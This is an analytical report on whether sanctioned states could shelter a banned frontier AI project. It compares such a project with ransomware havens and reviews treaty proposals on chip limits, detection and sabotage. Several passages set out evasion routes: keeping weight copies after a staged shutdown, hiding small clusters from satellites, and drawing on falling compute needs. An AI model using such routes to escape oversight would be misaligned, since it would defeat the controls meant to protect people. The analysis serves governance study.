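Only Kasatkin's case involved ransomware directly, and no court had convicted him. The exchange that freed Seleznev and Klyushin cannot show what Russia would have given up for them alone, because it also freed Vadim Krasikov, an FSB colonel serving a life sentence for a murder in Berlin. The two later exchanges each traded one foreign prisoner for one Russian, so they show more clearly what Russia would give up. In Kasatkin's case, the United States also lost a suspect whom a Paris court had agreed to hand over, according to Charter 97's *Moscow And Paris Exchange Frenchman Vinatier For Russian Kasatkin* (2026).

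Connections seem to have helped Seleznev and Klyushin get included in the exchange. Seleznev's father was a member of parliament. Klyushin's company worked for the government, and one of his alleged accomplices was among the Russians charged with hacking the Democratic Party. Even so, Seleznev spent ten years in custody before the exchange.

Russia gave up little in these exchanges because it could arrest more foreigners. It had jailed Fogel over medicinal cannabis and Vinatier under its law on "foreign agents". It traded them for its own citizens, whom its constitution protects from extradition. This should worry an AI team considering a move to Moscow, because foreign researchers there would not have that protection and their own governments would be eager to get them back.

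### Sanctions on hosting firms

Ransomware gangs rent many of their servers from "bulletproof" hosting companies, which ignore complaints and promise safety from the police. These companies are the closest counterpart to an AI project's data centre. The United States sanctioned one of them, Media Land of St Petersburg, in November 2025. In July 2026 it unsealed an indictment accusing three Russians linked to the company of helping hackers cause $62 million in damage (Lyngaas, 2026, *US indicts Russians alleged to be at center of major cybercrime network*). An FBI official told Lyngaas that, eight months after the sanctions, the three were "likely still shielding criminal activity".

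The State Department is offering up to $10 million for information about Media Land, including any use of the company by a foreign government, according to Townhall's *Russian Nationals Charged in Sprawling Cybercrime Scheme Targeting U.S. Infrastructure* (2026). The reward suggests Washington suspects a link to the Russian state but wants better evidence.

Other hosts adapted to sanctions. After the United States sanctioned Aeza Group in July 2025, Recorded Future saw it move some of its systems to a Serbian company and a British one while still taking payments through Russian services. Stark Industries moved some of its systems to a Moscow company before it was sanctioned. Zservers' website stayed online after sanctions, although several hackers said the service had shut down.

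In April 2025, three months before the US sanctions, Russian police arrested Aeza's chief executive and a co-founder for allegedly hosting BlackSprut, an online drug market. Customers complained of downtime, and competitors offered to host them. Aeza had also hosted part of a pro-Kremlin disinformation campaign, but this did not protect its executives from arrest once the company was linked to drug sales inside Russia.

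Sanctions on these firms do little harm to the Russian state, which keeps a hosting industry it can use while denying involvement. Western police have therefore targeted the parts of the business they can reach. In May 2026 European and North American authorities shut down First VPN, a service that had hidden ransomware attackers' locations since 2014. Chainalysis estimates that ransom payments fell by 35% in 2024, to about $814 million. Recorded Future thinks a significant reason was probably the collapse of two large gangs. Police were only partly responsible for the decline, since one gang collapsed after an international police operation but the other cheated its partners and disappeared.

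### When a host would sell its guests

Even if a sanctioned state has so little left to lose that it ignores threats, it may still respond to an offer, and harboring a fugitive gives it something to trade. If other governments offer concessions worth S for a project's surrender, the host gains by accepting when S is greater than V, the project's value to it. In the earlier invented example, hosting a project worth 10 to the state meant losing 15 in expected sanctions relief, so the state should accept an offer that restored that relief.

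The same offer could make a country more willing to take the project in. A government could host a project it had no use for if it expected to trade it away later, just as Russia can jail a teacher to exchange him later. The more other governments feared the project, the more they might offer for it, which would make shelter easier to find but less secure. They could weaken the incentive by refusing to make a deal, but only if they were prepared to leave the project running.

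The ransomware cases support this in part. Russia moved against REvil after the Colonial Pipeline attack had led the US and Russian presidents to discuss ransomware, and against Cryptex within days of Western action. But Western governments want Conti's leaders at least as much, and Russia appears not to have given them up. Foreign demand apparently leads to arrests only when the state would not gain more by leaving the suspects free. Russia's known concessions were also partial, since it made the arrests at home and is not believed to have extradited any of the REvil suspects.

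If a host agreed with other governments to shut down an AI project, partial compliance would be much more dangerous than with a ransomware group. The host could arrest the researchers and publicly switch off the servers, but keep a copy of the weights. The other governments would have trouble telling whether the host's engineers were still using the model. They would also have little recourse if relations broke down. In the REvil case, Russia's quarrel with Washington over Ukraine ended the cooperation behind the arrests.

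### What an AI project needs that hackers do not

A ransomware gang needs a few skilled people, ordinary computers and rented servers. Media Land's systems ran in China, Finland, the Netherlands and the United States as well as Russia, and Aeza moved part of its business abroad soon after the sanctions. A cluster for a 2025-class model would need a large site, which nobody could move quickly or hide from satellites, and a steady supply of smuggled parts. Pressure on suppliers would therefore hurt an AI project much more than it has hurt the gangs.

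A frontier AI project would need more than toleration. The police can shelter a hacker by doing nothing, and one corrupt officer sheltered the group in Perm for years. But only the government could find the land, power and chips for a large cluster, so the decision would belong to the Kremlin, which could not credibly deny involvement. The Kremlin's direct support might make the project safer from rival agencies, but it would leave the staff with only one protector. Recorded Future quoted an anonymous user of a Russian hacking forum who imagined state recruits working "in a golden cage with a collar", which may also describe life for a foreign AI team.

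Russia also has many gangs and can sacrifice one without losing the rest. It would probably have only one relocated AI project, and by closing it the state would lose its whole investment, possibly billions of dollars in servers. The Kremlin would have a stronger reason to keep the project if its model found weaknesses in foreign networks or sped up weapons research, because such a model could be worth more to Russia than any sanctions relief. Other governments would have the best chance of buying the project out before the Kremlin had seen how valuable the model was.

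## How a proposed AI treaty would deal with states outside it

If a host refused to give up a banned project, the governments behind the halt would need an agreed response. The most detailed published plan is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It is meant to prevent superintelligence, AI far better than people at every mental task, which the institute fears would cause human extinction. Members would deny chips to countries that stayed outside the treaty, and could attack a project that continued anyway. Iran is vulnerable to both measures. Russia and North Korea have nuclear weapons and a land border with China, so the plan would work against them mainly if China enforced it.

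### The limits on training and chips

The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Article V requires any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared site that inspectors can visit, and gives members 120 days to find and declare the clusters they already have. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about two years to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit.

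The limits are deliberately low because nobody can tell before training what a model will be able to do, and better algorithms make a training run of any given size produce a more capable model each year. DeepSeek V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, would already be over the limit. Other plans allow larger training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists four proposals that ban training above a fixed size, with limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

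The table applies the draft's limits to work described earlier.

| Work | Computing | Compared with the draft's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Four Titan XP cards running for 30 years in North Korea | 2 × 10²² FLOP | 2% of the limit for new models |
| Yandex's further training of Qwen3 | about 4 × 10²³ FLOP | 4 times the limit for existing models |
| Sber's GigaChat 4 (rough estimate) | 3.7 to 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4 to 9 times the limit for new models |
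| A run of GPT-4's size | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 20 times the limit for new models |
| Post-training by a relocated project (invented example) | 10²⁵ FLOP | 100 times the limit for existing models |

Russia would therefore break the treaty's rules even without sheltering outside developers. Article II presumes that unauthorised training above the limits is aimed at superintelligence, so other countries could treat the training of Sber's next large chatbot as grounds for action. If the limit were 10²⁷ FLOP, Sber could continue training models as before. There is no public evidence that Iran or North Korea has trained a model close to even the lower limit.

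The hardware rule is also strict. The 15 servers that could run a relocated project's model hold 120 H100s, more than seven times what an owner may keep undeclared. If used for post-training at 10% utilisation, the rate assumed earlier, they would exceed the limit for existing models in about three months.

### Staying out, joining and leaving

The treaty would allow only members to own AI chips or chip factories that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Article I states that "Non-Parties are denied such access for the safety of the Parties". Article VI sets a "presumption of denial" for selling AI chips, or the equipment that makes them, to non-members. Members would also need permission to sell non-members other modern chips, defined as those made with 28-nanometre or finer technology.

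The rule on ordinary chips could hurt even a heavily sanctioned country. Phones, laptops and many other products contain them, and Russia only aims to reach 65-nanometre production by 2030. The draft leaves unclear whether the rule covers chips inside finished goods. If the rule does cover them, and China applies it, Russia could lose much more by staying outside the treaty than from another round of Western export controls.

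The treaty also gives states a reason to join, because members could normally buy AI chips from each other if inspectors could check how they used them. Iran would in principle gain a lot, since Iranian buyers have paid three times the world price. But the United States bans nearly all trade with Iran for reasons unrelated to AI, and the draft has no clause that would lift such bans.

A country far behind in AI also gains when its rivals stop developing it. It gains even more if it continues while they stop, so rewards alone may not persuade it to join the treaty.

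The treaty's Executive Council would start with two members, the United States and China, and could admit others. A seat might attract Russia more than legal access to chips would. But the council would decide by consensus, so as a member Russia could block collective measures against North Korea.

A member may leave the treaty after 12 months' notice, but must hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment during that time. North Korea is a discouraging precedent. It left the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, and tested a bomb in 2006. The UN sanctions that followed did not end its programme. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT and also acquired nuclear weapons. The NPT can still count as a success because it has 191 members and only a few states have acquired nuclear weapons outside it. Scher and colleagues argue that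 even one failure would be too many for an AI treaty.

### Sanctions, vetoes and job offers

Article XII sets out what members may do about a project that breaks the limits, whether or not it is in a member state. Except in emergencies, they should first try measures such as trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

Western governments have already used most of these measures against all three states. Visa bans would make little difference to researchers who already faced arrest at home. Trade with China is the major exception, but the Executive Council could not call for sanctions without China's vote. An appeal to the Security Council would fail against Russia, which has a veto. It would probably also fail against Iran and North Korea, since Russia has already used its veto to end UN monitoring of the sanctions on North Korea and to obstruct monitoring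 of those on Iran.

Under a halt, governments could do more about researchers before they left than afterwards. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at about 5,000 and believe only a few hundred are critical to frontier work, few enough for governments to track where they work. The draft also cites the International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs. Two years before it opened, North Korea had tried to hire missile specialists who had almost no income. AI researchers put out of work by a halt would be much richer, but some might accept an offer from abroad to continue their research. Paying them to work on permitted projects would cost little compared with finding and closing a haven later.

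### Who controls the supply of chips

Denying chips to outsiders is practical because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines used for the finest circuits, and three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the fast memory that AI chips need. Taiwan would probably not sign the treaty as a state, so Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which it accepts international nuclear inspections without belonging to the NPT.

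These companies could not cut off the supply alone, because China makes AI chips, such as Huawei's Ascend series, and holds the largest known stock of smuggled Nvidia chips. If China joined the treaty, it would have to track each new chip from the factory to a declared site, and stop production at any factory where inspectors could not follow the chips. It would also have to bring its larger clusters of smuggled chips into declared sites. Dealers in Shenzhen would then have far fewer chips to sell to Russian or North Korean buyers.

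China could also sign the treaty and enforce it loosely, as it has with the UN ban on North Korean workers. Other members would struggle to prove it. The draft allows surprise inspections of suspect sites, but the Executive Council has to approve each one by consensus, so China could block an inspection on its own territory. The United States would have some leverage, because sales of chip-making equipment between members need the consent of both countries, and Washington could refuse to sell to China if it let chips leak to states outside the treaty. Neither rule matters if China fears superintelligence, because it would then have its own reasons to stop a project in a neighbouring country.

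Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a narrower plan that leaves China out. It is a "Secure Chips Agreement" among the countries that control the supply of advanced chips, which he lists as the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A new international agency would set safety rules for frontier AI, and countries that had not satisfied the agency could not import large numbers of the latest chips. Belfield foresees that a country might set itself up as a "compute haven", similar to a tax haven, and proposes cutting off its chip supply. His plan includes no military action, and a country could regain access by complying.

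This proposal would be easier to set up than the treaty, because it builds on existing export controls and could begin with a government register of chips that needs reports from only six companies. It would change little directly for Russia, Iran and North Korea, since American controls already deny them these chips, but it might do more about their suppliers. The last recorded owner would be responsible for a diverted chip, and a transit country could lose its own imports if it did not track its chips. Under such rules, a company like Shreya would have put India's own chip imports at risk, and the Indian government would have had a reason to stop it.

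Belfield acknowledges that his plan would encourage smuggling, training methods that use fewer chips, and domestic chip industries. In September 2024 he thought smuggling was still small and self-sufficiency was years or decades away. His view of smuggling now looks too optimistic. With China outside the agreement, Huawei could also sell any spare chips to Russia.

### Finding undeclared sites

Members could act only against sites they knew about. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones, which look more like ordinary commercial buildings. They acknowledge that this figure rests on one open study, in which a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four sites are little evidence for a general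 threshold, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that if a state actively hides a site, outsiders cannot rule out that it has one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Outsiders have fewer ways to search a country that refuses to cooperate, because survey aircraft need access to its airspace and getting electricity records requires help from its power companies. They must rely mainly on satellites, intelligence and informers.

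A site that trained a 2025-class model in nine months would use about 70 MW on average and should be easy to find. Post-training weights a project already had would take about 5 MW in the earlier example, so satellites might miss it. Splitting training across small sites makes satellite checks even less reliable.

Counting chips gives a rough upper limit on how many could be hidden. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. That is about 18 times the number needed to match a 2025-class model. Nothing suggests that most of these chips are in Russia, Iran or North Korea, but the count cannot rule it out.

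Informers may be more useful than satellites for detecting a relocated project, because its staff would know where the chips were. Under Article X, members would grant asylum to whistleblowers and their families and could not prosecute them in retaliation. It is unclear whether researchers who had taken part in banned training would also be protected from punishment for doing so. An explicit promise of immunity would require little of other governments and would appeal to people who had begun to fear their host state.

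### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, rely on rivalry between great powers instead of a treaty. They argue that each great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival could use it to dominate the world. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage might range from a covert cyberattack on a training run to an air strike on a data centre. To keep the threat of sabotage from starting a war, they recommend that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see what happens inside them.

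Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) deters a country through the threat of sabotage to its own large AI project. During a halt, the enforcing countries would have no frontier training runs for a host such as Russia to sabotage in return, so the host would have to retaliate in some other way. It might attack banks or power grids, which could make an enforcing government more reluctant to act.

Hendrycks and colleagues class terrorists and "small pariah states" as "rogue actors" and would deny them chips. North Korea fits this category, but Russia is too large for it. Russia also has no frontier project for other states to threaten. If a project relocated there, they could threaten it, but they would have to persuade the Kremlin that it would be destroyed before Russia benefited from it.

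One advantage of sabotage against a sanctioned host is that the host might need months or years to replace damaged servers. A cyberattack that ruined a few thousand chips could therefore do lasting harm without any bombing.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) says deterrence slows both sides but questions how long sabotage will remain possible. AI-driven surveillance and better defences against hacking could protect large projects from covert attack. The threat would then depend on missiles alone, "resulting in a dangerously unstable situation". Iran's nuclear programme offers a partial parallel. Scher and colleagues note that the Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly built by the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges in 2010. Both countries still bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, so the sabotage had delayed the programme without ending it.

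### Force against a nuclear-armed host

The last step in Article XII of the draft is "Protective Actions". Members could sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy its hardware by military means. A single member may act if it has "credible evidence" of a banned project, provided its response is "necessary and proportionate" and a last resort. It must state publicly what it is attacking and when it will stop, and it may not use the action to take territory or change a government. The Executive Council reviews the attack afterwards.

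Members promise not to treat an attack on a host state as aggression, but a host that never joined has made no such promise. The draft claims that self-defence covers pre-emptive strikes, which would not persuade a government under attack. The clause might keep the United States and China from fighting each other over a strike on a third country, but it would not stop that country from retaliating.

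The draft cites precedents from Iran and Iraq, neither of which had nuclear weapons. American and British aircraft bombed Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors. The strike on Sharif University showed that bombs can quickly remove Iran's computing power. But force had drawbacks even in Iran, because Iran attacked data centres in the Gulf during the same war.

The commentary on Article XII does not discuss a host with nuclear weapons. Elsewhere, Scher and colleagues describe a superintelligence built by a non-member as "comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange". If the two disasters are equally bad, a strike makes the world safer only when

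a × s > n

where a is the chance that the project would build superintelligence if left alone, s is the chance that the strike would prevent it, and n is the chance that the strike would lead to nuclear war. Suppose that a project in Russia has a 2% chance of success and that a strike would stop it half the time. The strike is then worthwhile only if the risk of nuclear war is below 1%.

The shortage of chips lowers *a*, which makes a strike harder to justify. Backup copies of the weights lower *s*, because the model would survive the strike. The host can make the same calculation and may conclude that nobody will attack. The threat would become credible only if the project seemed close to success, when there might be little time to act. Someone who thinks human extinction is far worse than a nuclear war would accept a higher risk of war, and so would someone who thinks superintelligence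 is near.

Nuclear weapons do not protect a host from every attack. Ukrainian drones have hit Russian energy sites without provoking a nuclear response. But Ukraine was already fighting for its survival, and Moscow might see an American strike on a state project very differently. Even a conventional war with North Korea could be disastrous because its artillery can reach Seoul. Governments would probably prefer to seize chips in transit. The US Navy already blockades Iranian ports, but it cannot stop lorries or trains crossing from China into Russia or North Korea.

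### Old chips and falling requirements

A ban on new sales does not affect chips a host already has. Belfield argues that stockpiling does not work because chips soon fall behind newer ones, which is true in a race, when rivals keep buying better hardware. If a halt stops the rivals too, an H100 in Moscow loses its value much more slowly. If one chip in ten failed each year, the example rate used earlier, a stock would take more than six years to shrink by half.

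Meanwhile, the number of chips a project needs would fall. At the threefold yearly efficiency gain that Epoch AI estimates, the 54,000 H100s needed for a 2025-class model would drop below 10,000, the size at which satellite detection becomes unreliable, in about a year and a half. The 140,000 needed for a 2026 frontier run would drop below that size in about two and a half years. Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to fail before the rest of the treaty does. Tracking new chips and monitoring declared sites should hold up better, because inspectors would know where those chips were.

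Scher and colleagues try to slow the decline with Article VIII, which bans research that greatly reduces the computing power needed to train AI. Members also could not fund, teach or publish such research. If the ban halved the yearly efficiency gain to 1.5 times, the drop from 54,000 chips to 10,000 would take about four years. Lowering the limits on training would help inspectors in member states keep up, though they would have to search for smaller sites after each cut. Researchers in the host country could continue the banned work, and inspectors would have no right to enter their offices.
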